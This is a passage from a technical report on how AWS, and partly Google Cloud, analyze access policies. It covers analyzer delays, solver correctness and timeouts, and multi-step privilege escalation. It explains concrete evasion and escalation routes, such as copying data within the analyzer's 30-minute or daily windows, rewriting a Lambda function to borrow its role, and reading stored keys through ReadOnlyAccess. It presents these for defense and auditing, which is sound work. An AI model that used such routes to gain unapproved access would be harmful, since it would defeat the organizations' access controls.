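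Access points can cause false alarms too. An access point is a separate way to reach a bucket, with its own policy, and a bucket's owner can delegate access control to an access point in another account. The analyzer doesn't read that access point's policy. If Block Public Access is off, it reports the bucket as public, even if the policy allows only one role. If Block Public Access is on, it reports access for the other account's access point instead. In either case, the bucket's owner has to ask the other account's owner who has access.

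AWS says that in the rare cases where the analyzer can't fully determine whether a statement grants external access, it reports the access so that the analysis stays sound. This precaution doesn't cover an alias or a region that the analyzer never examines.

### What can happen before a finding appears

Findings also take time to catch up with changes. The delays depend on what has changed:

| Change | Time until the analyzer takes it into account |
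|---|---|
| A policy on a resource | about 30 minutes |
| Block Public Access for a whole account | up to 6 hours |
| A multi-region access point for a bucket | up to 6 hours |
| An RCP | up to 24 hours |
| A policy change that the analyzer receives no notice of | up to 24 hours |
| Anything that affects internal access | until the next daily analysis |

The delay causes a false alarm when a change reduces access. If an administrator switches on Block Public Access for an account, S3 blocks the public immediately, but the analyzer may keep reporting a bucket as public for six hours. The delay also hides increases in access. If somebody switches the protection off, a bucket with a public policy may be open for six hours before a finding appears.

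An employee could steal a small database snapshot within thirty minutes by sharing it with an outside account, copying it there, and ending the sharing before the analyzer checks it. The daily internal analysis leaves even more time. A role could gain access to cs240 in the morning, copy every file, and lose access in the afternoon. If the analysis runs that night, the policies will already be back to what they were the day before. The analyzer doesn't examine access logs for these findings, so it wouldn't detect the copying later either.

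An administrator who has repaired a policy can have the analyzer rescan the resource instead of waiting. Rescanning is less useful for discovering a problem, because somebody must already know which resource to scan. The custom policy checks avoid the delay because they run before a policy takes effect, but they would have to cover every way of changing a policy. A company that wants to catch mistakes in both planned and other changes needs the checks for the former and the findings for the latter.

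## Is a proof about the model a proof about the real cloud?

Amazon Science's retrospective *A decade of mathematical certainty* promises customers "mathematical proof of what their policies actually permit". The proof is about a formula that AWS wrote to model its authorization engine. It applies to the real cloud only if the formula matches the engine and the solver's answer about the formula is correct. The solver also has to finish in time to produce a proof.

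### Testing the model against the engine

Barnett and colleagues checked their model of the engine by conformance testing, which means running the same cases through several programs and comparing the answers. They compared three programs:

- the model in IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer
- the engine's own Java code
- a program that they wrote by hand from AWS's public documentation.

Each test consisted of a set of policies and a request, and the three programs had to agree on whether to grant the request. Useful tests were hard to find because random policies and requests are mostly meaningless, and policies are too complicated for tools that work out test inputs from a program's code. Barnett and colleagues therefore varied only the outcome of each policy: allow, explicit deny or implicit deny. Many different policies can produce the same outcome, but the engine combines outcomes by the same rules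 regardless of how they were produced.

This keeps the number of tests small. In the example of Ace and the photo bucket, the engine needs three outcomes, so there are 3³ = 27 combinations. It should grant the request in only three of them:

| Photo's policy for account 111 | Photo's policy for Ace | Ace's policy |
|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | allow |
| allow | implicit deny | allow |
| implicit deny | allow | allow |

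Of the other 24 combinations, 19 contain an explicit deny, and the remaining five lack an allow that the request needs.

Covering all the policy types took about 1,500 tests, and the model matched the engine's result on every one. The program based on the documentation got two kinds of edge case wrong. One was the combination of NotPrincipal and a permissions boundary, described earlier, before AWS added the warning about it. Developers outside AWS can't read the engine's code, so an analyzer that followed the old documentation would have contained the same errors.

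The tests deliberately did not check the meaning of individual policies. If Zelkova mistranslated ForAllValues and required every request to the open queue to have a source, all 1,500 tests could still succeed, because they only need some policy that allows a request and some policy that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues considered this omission acceptable because Zelkova had been in use for more than seven years and AWS had tested it heavily, but they give no results from AWS's tests.

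### A formally verified engine

AWS's replacement of the engine itself shows what kinds of error such testing can miss. The old engine was about a decade old, and its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not affect existing customers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how they spent four years building a new one:

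1. They studied the old engine's code and documentation and wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They wrote it to be clear rather than fast.
2. They proved 52 properties of the specification, for example that a matching deny overrides every allow.
3. They wrote a fast implementation in Dafny and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification.
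4. They built a compiler that turns this implementation into readable Java, so that engineers who didn't know Dafny could review it.
5. They ran the result alongside the old engine on real requests and compared the decisions.

Wildcard matching is an example of the third step. The specification defines it in a few lines. At each \*, it tries both skipping the \* and letting it absorb one more character, which is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The implementation takes at most quadratic time but is 220 lines long, and half of those lines exist only to help the proof. Once the proof succeeds, reviewers can rely on the short definition.

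The proof connects the implementation to the specification, but it can't show that the specification describes the old engine. That took testing:

| Comparison with the old engine | Differences found |
|---|---|
| Artificial requests, early specification | 13 |
| Real requests, during 2023 | 7 |
| Real requests, final version (10¹⁵ of them) | none |
| Real requests, first month after launch | none |

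The seven differences in the second row all came from the specification, not from the proofs or the tools. In one, the developers had ignored milliseconds in dates and times, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine kept the milliseconds, which led to a different decision on some real requests. Other differences involved unusual wildcards and the representation of Unicode text.

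AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024, and the engine makes decisions about three times as fast as the old one. Before releasing an optimization, its developers can now prove that it doesn't change any decision.

The differences Chakarov and colleagues describe all concern how a single policy matches a request, which the 1,500 conformance tests didn't check. The earlier tests with artificial requests had also missed them. Zelkova's translation is a separate description of the same policy language, so it could easily contain a few errors of this kind. AWS could look for them in the same way, by putting values from real requests into Zelkova's formulas and comparing the results with the engine's decisions. Barnett and colleagues don't report such a test.

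The verified engine doesn't make Barnett and colleagues' model unnecessary either. Under the main rule in the engine's specification, a list of policies allows a request if at least one policy allows it and none denies it. If the engine applied this rule to all of Ace's policies at once, it would grant the request in case B, where only Ace's own account allows it. Presumably the engine applies the rule to smaller groups of policies and then combines the results across accounts, which is the step their model covers.

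### Why "no such request" needs a proof

Even if the formula is right, the solver can still give a wrong answer. One of its two possible answers is easy to check. If the solver finds that an anonymous visitor can read Answer.pdf under policy Y, the flawed policy for cs240, anyone can put these values into the formula and confirm that the allow statement matches and the deny statement doesn't.

If the solver reports that no such request exists, there is no example to test against the real cloud. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a wrong answer of this kind creates false assurance exactly where assurance matters. For access policies, it could leave an open bucket undetected.

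The remedy is for the solver to write down its reasoning so that a separate program can check it. For example, the comparison of X and Y earlier had to rule out a request that X grants to teaching assistants and Y denies to students. A proof could look like this:

1. p = tas (from X)
2. p = students (from Y)
3. p can't be both "tas" and "students", because they are different texts.
4. Lines 1, 2 and 3 contradict each other.

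The checker only confirms that the first two lines come from the formula, that the third is true, and that the fourth follows. Because it doesn't have to search for anything, it can be much smaller than a solver. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code and cvc5 about 358,000, according to *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

The third line shows why SMT proofs are harder to produce than SAT proofs. The solver has to justify every fact it uses about text, numbers or bit patterns, as well as every simplification it makes before the search. The fact in this example is obvious, but proving that every text matching ab\*b\*b\*b also matches a\*b\*b\*b takes more steps.

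Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month search using automatically generated inputs, which led to 20 bug reports for Z3 and 20 for cvc5. In one case, Z3 returned an invalid solution to a formula involving a cosine, an error that a simple check catches. Philipp found a more dangerous kind of error in Z3 and three other solvers, which reported that there was no solution when there was one. He also found errors in three proof checkers, and a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one in its input. None of these bugs came from access policies, so they may never have affected Zelkova.

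### How far solvers can prove their answers

Producing proofs slows solvers down, by amounts that vary widely. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories*, produced proofs for a class of problems that AWS solves in production, including questions about connections in a graph. This slowed the solver by about 7% on average and 29% at worst. The slowdown seems larger for Z3. In Shah and colleagues' tests on queries from program verification, Z3 solved nearly all of them without producing proofs. With proofs, it solved 83% within ten seconds and 98% within a minute. The comparison is biased toward Z3 without proofs, because the queries came from projects that had already used it successfully.

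Both of the newest systems produce or check proofs routinely, but neither handles text:

- Sundance, which Shah and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, AWS and EPFL, gives a proof with every "no solution" answer. It has only about 13,600 lines of code. It supports arithmetic and several other kinds of reasoning that program verifiers need, but not the string constraints that access policies need.
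- Philipp used AI agents to write proof checkers and to prove the checkers correct. They confirmed all 3,726 answers in a test on program verification queries, in about the same time as the original verification took. The checkers accept only the kinds of formula that one program verifier generates.

The solver cvc5 can produce proofs about text too. *Lean-SMT* (2025) reports that cvc5 occasionally leaves gaps in its proofs, and that a checker called Ethos verified 98% of the proofs on one set of benchmarks. AWS wanted to adopt cvc5 partly because its proofs could confirm "no such request" answers.

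However, Zelkova takes the first answer from several solvers, so checking every answer would mean waiting for cvc5's proof even when another solver finished first. Published descriptions of Zelkova don't mention proof checking as part of its normal operation.

A checked proof would also leave the first problem unsolved, because it confirms only that the formula has no solution. Philipp tried to close this gap for a program verifier by also checking the last part of the translation. In the fourth round of review, a reviewer found that two parts of the system read the same specially written symbol differently, which led the system to certify a false claim even though all its own tests had passed. Translating access policies carries similar risks, since a policy's meaning can depend on how a program reads a single unusual character.

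### What happens when a solver runs out of time

By 2022, AWS was running about a billion solver queries a day, and even a small loss of speed could affect customers. AWS had hoped to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. It compared the two on about 15,000 of Zelkova's slower queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. cvc5 answered some queries that CVC4 couldn't, but timed out on some that CVC4 could answer.

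AWS found and fixed the cause of these timeouts, but CVC4 was still twice as fast on many easier queries. The delay mattered because S3 calls Zelkova while a customer is waiting to save a bucket policy. In Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who helped develop cvc5, says that changing a solver's code makes it do better 80% of the time and worse 20% of the time.

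A single query that starts timing out can cause an outage. Suppose a company shares a bucket with a partner's account, and Zelkova has always shown that the policy isn't public. After a solver upgrade, the same query times out. AWS counts a timeout as "public", so Block Public Access can lock the partner out even though nobody has changed the policy. AWS gives the example of a smart lock that depends on such a check, where a timeout could keep people out of their own home.

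The rule protects secrecy, but it also means that a harmless-looking change to a solver can threaten access, just as an attacker can.

Even the order of a formula's parts can affect how long a solver takes. X ∧ ¬Y and ¬Y ∧ X mean the same thing, but a solver may try different steps first and take much longer on one of them. AWS tested this by making five shuffled versions of each query, with the parts reordered and the variables renamed. cvc5's solving time varied widely, and it failed to answer several of the shuffled queries in time. CVC4 was more stable, although cvc5 solved more of the original queries.

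The verified engine's developers had the same trouble, because Dafny uses an SMT solver to check proofs. Proofs often failed after unrelated changes, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. Chakarov and colleagues made the proofs more stable by spelling out more of the steps, so the solver had fewer to find. The proofs for the part of the engine that handles text grew from 300 lines to 1,100, and the number of unstable proof tasks across the project fell from 41 to four. AWS can do this for its own engine, where a failed proof only delays a release, but it can't rewrite a customer's policy by hand whenever a query is slow.

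### Several solvers at once

Zelkova's answer to this problem is its portfolio, the group of solvers that it runs in parallel. A query fails only if every solver in the portfolio fails, so AWS could benefit from cvc5's strengths without losing CVC4's. It added the new solver and kept the old one:

| Year | Solvers in the portfolio |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Z3, CVC4, Z3Automata |
| 2022 | Z3, CVC4, a Z3-based automata solver, cvc5 |
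| 2025 | Z3, CVC4, cvc5, NFA2SAT |

CVC4 was thus still in use three years after AWS first tried to replace it. With each new release, AWS has to decide again whether to upgrade or add another version. It faced this choice with cvc5 version 1.0.0 because that release was also faster on some queries and slower on others.

AWS itself has to fix any bugs found in the old solver versions it keeps, since the solvers' developers may no longer maintain them. AWS also tests each new version extensively before using it.

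Using a portfolio of solvers makes timeouts rarer but increases the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If the first solver to finish wrongly reports that no request satisfies the query, Zelkova accepts its answer, even if the others would have found one. AWS could require a second solver to agree before accepting that no such request exists, but then every such answer would take as long as the second-fastest solver. Checking a proof from the fastest solver would make a second solver's agreement unnecessary, if the fastest solver could produce one.

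### What people outside AWS can test

Almost all the evidence that the model matches the engine comes from AWS. Its employees wrote the model, the conformance tests and the new engine's specification, and nobody outside AWS can repeat the comparison on 10¹⁵ real requests. The results on timeouts and portfolios also come from AWS, but they are easier to believe because most are unflattering.

Outsiders have been able to test the solvers more freely because Z3 and cvc5 are open source. The bug searches show that these solvers can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong about access policies. A long list of bugs may partly reflect how hard people have looked.

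Customers can also test the whole chain without seeing any code. They could write a policy, run IAM Access Analyzer's specified-access check on it, and then send real requests for the checked access from a test account. The account should have no other policies that grant this access, because the check covers only one policy. If the check returns PASS but AWS grants a request, the analysis has missed an access. Unusual wildcards and Unicode characters would be good places to start, because AWS's own specification got those wrong.

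## Can a principal reach by several steps what no single request grants?

Even a perfect model of the engine covers only one request at a time. A role that cannot read a file under the current policies may still be able to gain that access, because some requests let a principal use another identity or change the policies themselves. Transitive access is access that a principal gains through a chain of permitted steps, none of which grants it directly. In *CloudLens*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024) consider it a key limitation of Zelkova that it analyzes only the current state.

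### A role that can't read the answers

Suppose the course bucket cs240 has policy X, which lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The department has a Lambda function, grader, which marks homework. The function needs the answers, so it runs under its own role, grader-role, whose identity-based policy lets it read every file in cs240. A student programmer maintains the function under the role webdev. This role can change the function's code and run the function, but no policy gives webdev access to the bucket.

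A solver that looks for a request by webdev to read Answer.pdf finds none. But webdev can get the answers in three steps:

| Step | Principal | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | webdev | change grader's code so that it returns the answers | granted |
| 2 | webdev | run grader | granted |
| 3 | grader-role | read cs240/Answer.pdf | granted |

The engine decides all three requests correctly, and each policy looks reasonable by itself. An internal access analyzer for cs240 should list grader-role but not webdev. AWS says internal findings cover "complex access paths", but by this it means access that results from combining identity-based and resource-based policies, not access through a chain of principals.

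To fix this, the department has to limit who can change the function's code to people who are already allowed to see the answers. It can't reduce grader-role's permissions instead, because the function needs to read the answers.

### How one identity leads to another

Somebody who reviews policies for transitive access should look for four kinds of step:

| Step | Permission to look for | What the principal gains |
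|---|---|---|
| Taking on a role | assuming a role whose trust policy allows the principal | the role's temporary credentials |
| Running code in a service that holds a role | changing a function's code, or passing a role to a new function or virtual machine | whatever the role can do |
| Changing a policy | editing the policies on users, roles or resources | a new allow, or the removal of a deny |
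| Reading stored credentials | reading secrets or a function's settings | the identity that a password or key belongs to |

In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) searched a large financial institution's accounts for chains of steps that give a principal access no single request grants. Editing a role's trust policy and assuming a role were among the most common intermediate steps. They note that these results reflect one institution's setup, not AWS customers in general.

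Some steps depend on controls outside the access policies. Anyone who can log in to a virtual machine can use the machine's role, but network rules and login keys determine who can log in. Shevrin and Margalit assume in their model that anyone can, so the model doesn't miss chains of this kind, but it may report some that a firewall would block.

### Computing everything a principal can reach

If the links between identities are fixed, a simple algorithm finds all of a principal's transitive access:

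1. Start with a set that contains only the principal.
2. For each member p of the set and each principal q outside it, check whether p can act as q.
3. Add every such q to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
5. Check which resources each member of the set can access directly.

The set in step 4 is the closure of the starting principal. In symbols, with s as the starting principal:

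- C₀ = {s}
- Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {q : some p in Cₖ can act as q}

For webdev, the first round adds grader-role and the second adds nothing, assuming that grader-role can only read files. Step 5 then shows that grader-role can read Answer.pdf, so webdev can read it through grader-role. The algorithm always stops because the set only grows and the number of principals is finite.

Each check in step 2 is a question about effective permissions, so a tool such as IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer could answer it. For a function f that runs under q, the check is:

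(p can change f's code) ∧ (p can run f)

Unlike the policies that apply to a single request, these two parts must not share all their unknowns, because changing the code and running it are separate requests, which p can send at different times and from different networks. Reading the bucket is a third request, and it comes from the function, so a condition on webdev's own network address would not block that read.

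The number of checks is a problem for large organizations. An organization with 70,000 users and roles, the limit for internal access findings, has

70,000 × 69,999 = 4,899,930,000

ordered pairs of principals. At the median of 182 milliseconds that Barnett and colleagues measured, one query for each pair would take 28 years in sequence, or about 25 hours with 10,000 queries running in parallel. Several kinds of link would multiply this. The closure of a single principal is much cheaper. If it contains ten principals, the algorithm needs at most about 700,000 checks for each kind of link.

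Most of these checks are also unnecessary, because real graphs have few links. tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* (2021) shows the output of PMapper, an open-source tool that draws such graphs, for an account with 153 users and roles. PMapper recorded 303 of the 23,256 possible links, or 1.3%. The true share is higher, because the account had 37 administrators who could presumably act as any other user or role. That would add up to 5,624 links, so PMapper evidently doesn't record them.

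An analyzer can use this by starting from the trust policies. A principal can assume a role only if the role's trust policy allows it, so if the policy lists only two users, the analyzer can skip the other 69,997 principals. This helps less when a trust policy lists a whole account, because any user or role in that account might qualify.

### When the steps change the policies

A principal that can edit policies can also create links that weren't there when the search began. Shevrin and Margalit illustrate this with a role called dept2/Admin, which can create and edit any role whose name begins with dept2/, except itself. A bucket called classified lets only dept1 roles read its files and explicitly denies everyone else.

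dept2/Admin can read the bucket's files in four steps, even though it appears to have no access. It can create a new dept2 role with full storage permissions, assume that role, delete the bucket's policy, including its deny, and then read the files. The closure algorithm misses this chain because the new role didn't exist at the start and the deny was still in force when the algorithm checked who could read the bucket.

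A cautious analyzer can treat every principal that can freely create roles or edit policies as an administrator of the account. It then finds this chain, but it can also raise false alarms. For example, if an SCP stopped everyone from deleting or changing the bucket's policy, the analyzer would still flag dept2/Admin.

An exact analysis is harder because a principal can lose permissions along the way. A policy may contain both allow and deny statements, so a principal that attaches it to itself gains some permissions and loses others. Shevrin and Margalit point out that an attacker may have to give up a permission before gaining more. The order of the steps then matters, and a search has to track the state of all the policies, not just a growing set of identities.

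### Why no algorithm works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that the general form of this question has no algorithm. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. (Subjects also have columns, since one subject can have rights over another.) Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A system also has a fixed list of commands that change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present. It can then enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it with a friend:

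if own is in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file)

A table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter the right into a cell that didn't have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a table is unsafe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every system and every starting table.

The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The table represents the machine as follows:

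| Turing machine | Access table |
|---|---|
| a cell on the tape | a subject |
| the cell contains the symbol X | the subject has the right X to itself |
| the machine is at this cell, in state q | the subject has the right q to itself |
| the next cell on the tape | a subject that this one owns |
| the last cell visited so far | the subject has the right "end" to itself |

Each instruction of the Turing machine becomes one or two commands. When the machine moves beyond the last cell, a command creates a new subject. The machine reaches its final state exactly when some subject acquires the right representing that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

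The computer that Petersen's wildcard patterns described had a limited memory, but here each new subject adds more. If the commands can't create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as the wildcard problem. Other restrictions have different effects:

| Restriction | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| commands can't delete or destroy anything | no |
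| each command performs a single operation | yes, but NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| commands can't create anything | yes, but PSPACE-complete |

The second row comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* summarizes. The question would remain undecidable even if permissions could never be removed. The third row is decidable because a command with one operation can't both create an object and give anyone rights to it. All new objects therefore start out alike, and a chain never needs more than one of them.

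An administrator is more likely to ask about a particular principal and resource than about a right in general. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this version of the question is undecidable too. They also found an error in the 1976 proof for commands with a single operation. The proof assumed that deletions never help cause a leak, but under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and then entering it again counts as one. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds.

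An algorithm may still exist for a particular system, as Harrison and colleagues noted. They expected people who verify operating systems to work on restricted cases.

### A model with a fast answer

The take-grant model is such a case. Instead of letting each system define its own commands, it fixes four rules, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out for a graph of subjects and objects:

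- **Take.** If x has the right "take" over y, x can copy any right that y has.
- **Grant.** If x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create.** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** x can give up its rights over y.

If the graph contains only subjects, x can obtain a right to z exactly when some subject already has that right and a path of take and grant links connects x to that subject. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Adding objects makes the condition more complicated, but the check still takes linear time. The model also allows unlimited creation of subjects and objects, so creation alone doesn't make safety undecidable.

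The direction of the links doesn't matter. Suppose Ann can grant rights to Ben but can't take any from him, and Ben can read a file. Ann creates an object that she can take rights from and grant rights to. She then gives Ben the right to grant rights to it. Ben grants the object his right to read the file, and Ann takes that right from the object.

This only works if Ben cooperates. Snyder therefore also analyzes theft, where nobody who has the right at the start grants it to anyone else. The cloud example is closer to theft, since webdev can take any right grader-role has by controlling grader's code, without grader-role granting it.

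AWS policies don't fit the take-grant model exactly. In the model, anyone who has a right can always use it, but in AWS a deny statement or a condition can still block the request.

### What makes the cloud case decidable

Customers can create roles and write new policies, so AWS is closer to the general model than to take-grant. To guarantee a definite answer, a tool has to simplify the problem. The closure algorithm does this by fixing the set of principals and the links between them, which leaves a finite number of checks. Its answer covers chains of any length, as long as no step changes a policy.

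Shevrin and Margalit allow policies to change but keep the number of possible states finite. Their model allows a fixed number of new resources and records only whether a policy is in its original form, updated or deleted, not the text of an edited policy. An attacker would write the most permissive policy possible, so they assume that an updated policy allows everything and denies nothing. The model also leaves out time and network addresses. If it can't evaluate a condition, they assume that the condition doesn't stop the attacker.

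If the number of states is finite, a program can in principle explore them all, but the search may still be slow. Harrison and colleagues noted that real systems can also create only a limited number of objects, which makes safety decidable but no easier to decide in practice.

In a third approach, Kazdagli and colleagues describe the cloud as a list of facts, such as "user u1 belongs to group g1" or "role r1 can delete bucket ds1". An attacker's actions add facts to the list. They prove that finding an attack is NP-hard in their model, even though the closure needs only a limited number of checks. The difference probably comes from their rule that each identity can take on only one role in a given plan. The closure requires no choice between roles, because a principal keeps everything it has reached.

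### Four tools compared

The published tools combine a method for deciding single steps with a method for finding chains:

| Tool | How it decides a step | How it finds chains | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Invariants (Amazon) | Zelkova | queries on a graph | Amazon's own services before launch |
| Shevrin and Margalit's model checker | a formula based on AWS's documentation | a solver that tries longer and longer chains | about 100 accounts of a financial institution |
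| CloudExploit (Kazdagli and colleagues) | a list of facts extracted from policies | a planner, which searches for the shortest sequence of actions | 14 companies' AWS configurations |
| PMapper | local simulation of AWS's rules | paths in a graph | no comparable study |

*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) describes Security Invariants, which sends Zelkova standard questions about policies and uses the answers to draw links between resources. A second program, Apache Jena, then searches the resulting graph for dangerous patterns. In the paper's example, role R1 can assume R2, R2 can assume R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. R1 can therefore make itself an administrator, although no single link shows this.

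Real chains are mostly short. In the financial institution, 60% of the results had only one step, so they weren't chains, and only two results had five steps. CloudExploit's plans mostly have two or three actions, but this overstates their length because the count includes choosing which user the attacker has compromised. In one three-action plan, a user with full control of a bucket deletes it. CloudExploit found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of six kinds of attack, such as deleting or stealing data. Analyzing single requests would have been enough to find many of these users.

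**How fast are the tools?** Amazon's tool can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours by running many reviews in parallel. The time for a single review varies a lot. One of 646,631 resources took 4.4 hours, while one of 457,370 took 12.3 hours. Shevrin and Margalit planted chains of one to five steps in accounts with 200 to 700 resources, and their tool found each one in less than 40 seconds. A two-step chain across 80 accounts took six and a half minutes. These times depend on replacing all text with true-or-false variables that record which patterns the text matches. When they left text in the formulas, the solver didn't find the five-step chain within 20 minutes in any of the accounts. CloudExploit's planner sometimes ran out of memory, so Kazdagli and colleagues split the data by account, which could hide chains that cross between accounts.

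**How many findings are false alarms?** For Amazon's tool, the teams that built the services marked 7% of findings as not useful. Most of these were real weaknesses that another control already covered, and only 0.1% of all findings were errors by the tool. These figures cover all the tool's checks, many of which concern encryption or logging, so the rates for chains could differ. Shevrin and Margalit report that all their results were correct and estimate that about half described problems somebody should fix. In one case, somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing the account number in its deny statement, so the deny didn't apply to the intended role and several chains became possible.

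Nobody has measured how many chains these tools miss on real accounts. On a public benchmark of 31 known escalation methods, CloudExploit found 19. The other 12 involve services that its model leaves out. Shevrin and Margalit's tool found no chain for 42 of the security team's 141 questions, but it searched only up to ten steps. They had removed the part of the algorithm that can rule out longer chains, and they advise examining each of these 42 cases further.

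Kazdagli and colleagues also report that CloudExploit found far more vulnerable users than PMapper did. The comparison is unfair because PMapper searches only for paths to administrator rights, while CloudExploit searches for six kinds of attack. Kazdagli and colleagues describe PMapper as scanning policies for dangerous permissions, but its developer, Steringer (2021), writes in *Tool Release* that it simulates how AWS evaluates policies, including SCPs, permissions boundaries and some resource-based policies. Simulation works better for links than for the questions in earlier sections, because a link's principal, action and target are all known and only the conditions could still vary.

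Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* describes a tool that finds, in PMapper's graph, links from ordinary principals to administrators and tries to break them. A later version of PMapper, described on GitHub's *Principal Mapper* page, can map a whole organization and its links to outside accounts.

### The trouble with "read-only"

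ReadOnlyAccess is a policy that AWS writes and maintains, and customers can attach it to their own users and roles. Its name suggests that the holder can look at everything but change nothing. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy, rates it as high risk because it allows its holder to read secrets:

| What the holder can read | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| values in Parameter Store, a service for storing settings | some are passwords, and the holder can read encrypted ones if the key's policy allows it |
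| the settings of every Lambda function | they often contain credentials |
| every file in S3 and every DynamoDB table | the data itself may be confidential |

Suppose the university gives an auditor ReadOnlyAccess, and grader's settings contain an administrator's access key. The auditor's role can't change anything by itself. But the auditor can read the key, use it to act as the administrator, and change whatever the administrator can.

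Shevrin and Margalit's model would miss this chain because it does not include reading as a step towards further access. They assume that an attacker already knows which resources exist, so reading about them adds nothing. The assumption is reasonable for names and settings but not for passwords and keys.

The omission is hard to repair because a policy shows who can read a secret but not what the secret gives access to. To stay sound, an analyzer would have to assume that any secret might grant access to any identity, which would cause many false alarms. Letting the analyzer read the secrets would allow it to work out which identities they belong to, but would also make it an attractive target for attackers. A stored password may also belong to a service outside AWS, where AWS's policies don't apply.

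ReadOnlyAccess also changes often. IAMTrail has recorded 113 versions since 2019, or about one every three or four weeks. The October 30, 2026 version covers 3,061 actions. Some of its entries are wildcards, such as s3:Get\*, so the policy also covers any new action that matches one, even if AWS doesn't edit the text.

Customers don't make these changes, so a check in their deployment pipeline won't run when one occurs. A closure computed in September may be out of date by November, even if nobody in the organization has edited a policy. Customers could run the new-access check on each new version and recompute the closure if the check fails.

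IAMTrail recommends AWS's ViewOnlyAccess policy instead for people who only need to see how resources are set up. Its rating is based only on the policy's text, and it notes that SCPs and permissions boundaries may still block the access. The university could therefore keep ReadOnlyAccess for the auditor and add a boundary that denies reading parameters and function settings. That deny would still apply if AWS added more permissions to ReadOnlyAccess.

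## What do comparable analyzers do on other clouds and in open source?

Nearly all the tools described so far analyze AWS policies. Zelkova needs solvers that can reason about text because AWS customers can combine wildcards with denies and apply both to names of any length. Other systems have different policy languages, and some are simple enough that a program can look up the answer.

### Google Cloud's tree of resources

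Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree. An organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as storage buckets. Administrators can attach an allow policy at any level. The policy is a list of bindings, each of which gives certain members a role, which in Google's terminology is a named set of permissions, not an identity. The effective policy on a resource is the union of its own policy and those of everything above it in the tree (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, 2023).

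If the university used Google Cloud, it might have these bindings:

| Level | Binding |
|---|---|
| Organization | auditors can view all files |
| Computer science project | teaching assistants can edit files |
| Bucket cs240 | students can read files |

All three groups can read the files in cs240. No allow policy can cancel another, so a program only has to walk up the tree from the bucket and collect the bindings.

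Google's Policy Analyzer does this. Users typically fill in one or two of three fields (principals, access and resources), and the analyzer returns every matching binding. They can ask who can read a dataset, for example, or which virtual machines a certain person can delete. However, Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview* lists several kinds of policy that the analyzer doesn't read:

| What the analyzer leaves out | Effect on its answer |
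|---|---|
| deny policies, principal access boundaries, and a setting that keeps storage private | reports access that Google would block |
| access control lists on storage, and permissions inside Kubernetes clusters | misses access that these grant |
| allow policies above the scope of the query | misses inherited access |

The analyzer is therefore not sound, and it is less precise wherever a company relies on deny rules. The last gap is the easiest to avoid, by querying the whole organization. In the university's case, that query would include the auditors, whom a query for only the computer science project would miss.

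Bindings can also have conditions. The analyzer can evaluate those that depend on the resource's name or, if the user supplies a time, on the date and time. It drops a binding whose condition is false. If it can't evaluate a condition, it keeps the binding and marks it "CONDITIONAL", so the user has to judge whether a request could meet the condition.

An optional setting covers some transitive access. Google's service accounts are identities for programs, and other principals with the right permissions can impersonate them. With the setting on, the analyzer runs an extra query for each service account in the results to find out who can impersonate it. Google Cloud describes only one round of these queries, which would find a two-step chain but not a longer one. Queries can also cover AI agents' identities as principals, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*. Agents can also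 run the analyzer as a tool, but Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that the impersonation setting is then off by default.

Policy Analyzer lists access but doesn't check it against a requirement. Gouglidis and colleagues wanted administrators to be able to verify their own requirements. They used NuSMV, a model checker that explores every state a system can reach, and tested it on three examples from Google's documentation. In one, Bob is an editor of a project and Alice can publish on one of its message topics. They wrote Bob's inherited access to the topic by hand as a second rule. NuSMV correctly rejected the claims that Alice can publish throughout the project and that she can delete the topic.

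These examples are too small to show that a model checker is necessary. The largest has five resources, and tables in the paper already show who has which role on each one. Model checkers are most useful when a system changes from one state to another, as in Shevrin and Margalit's search for multi-step attacks, but here the policies never change. The examples also leave out conditions, which a simple lookup can't handle.

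### Azure's wildcards

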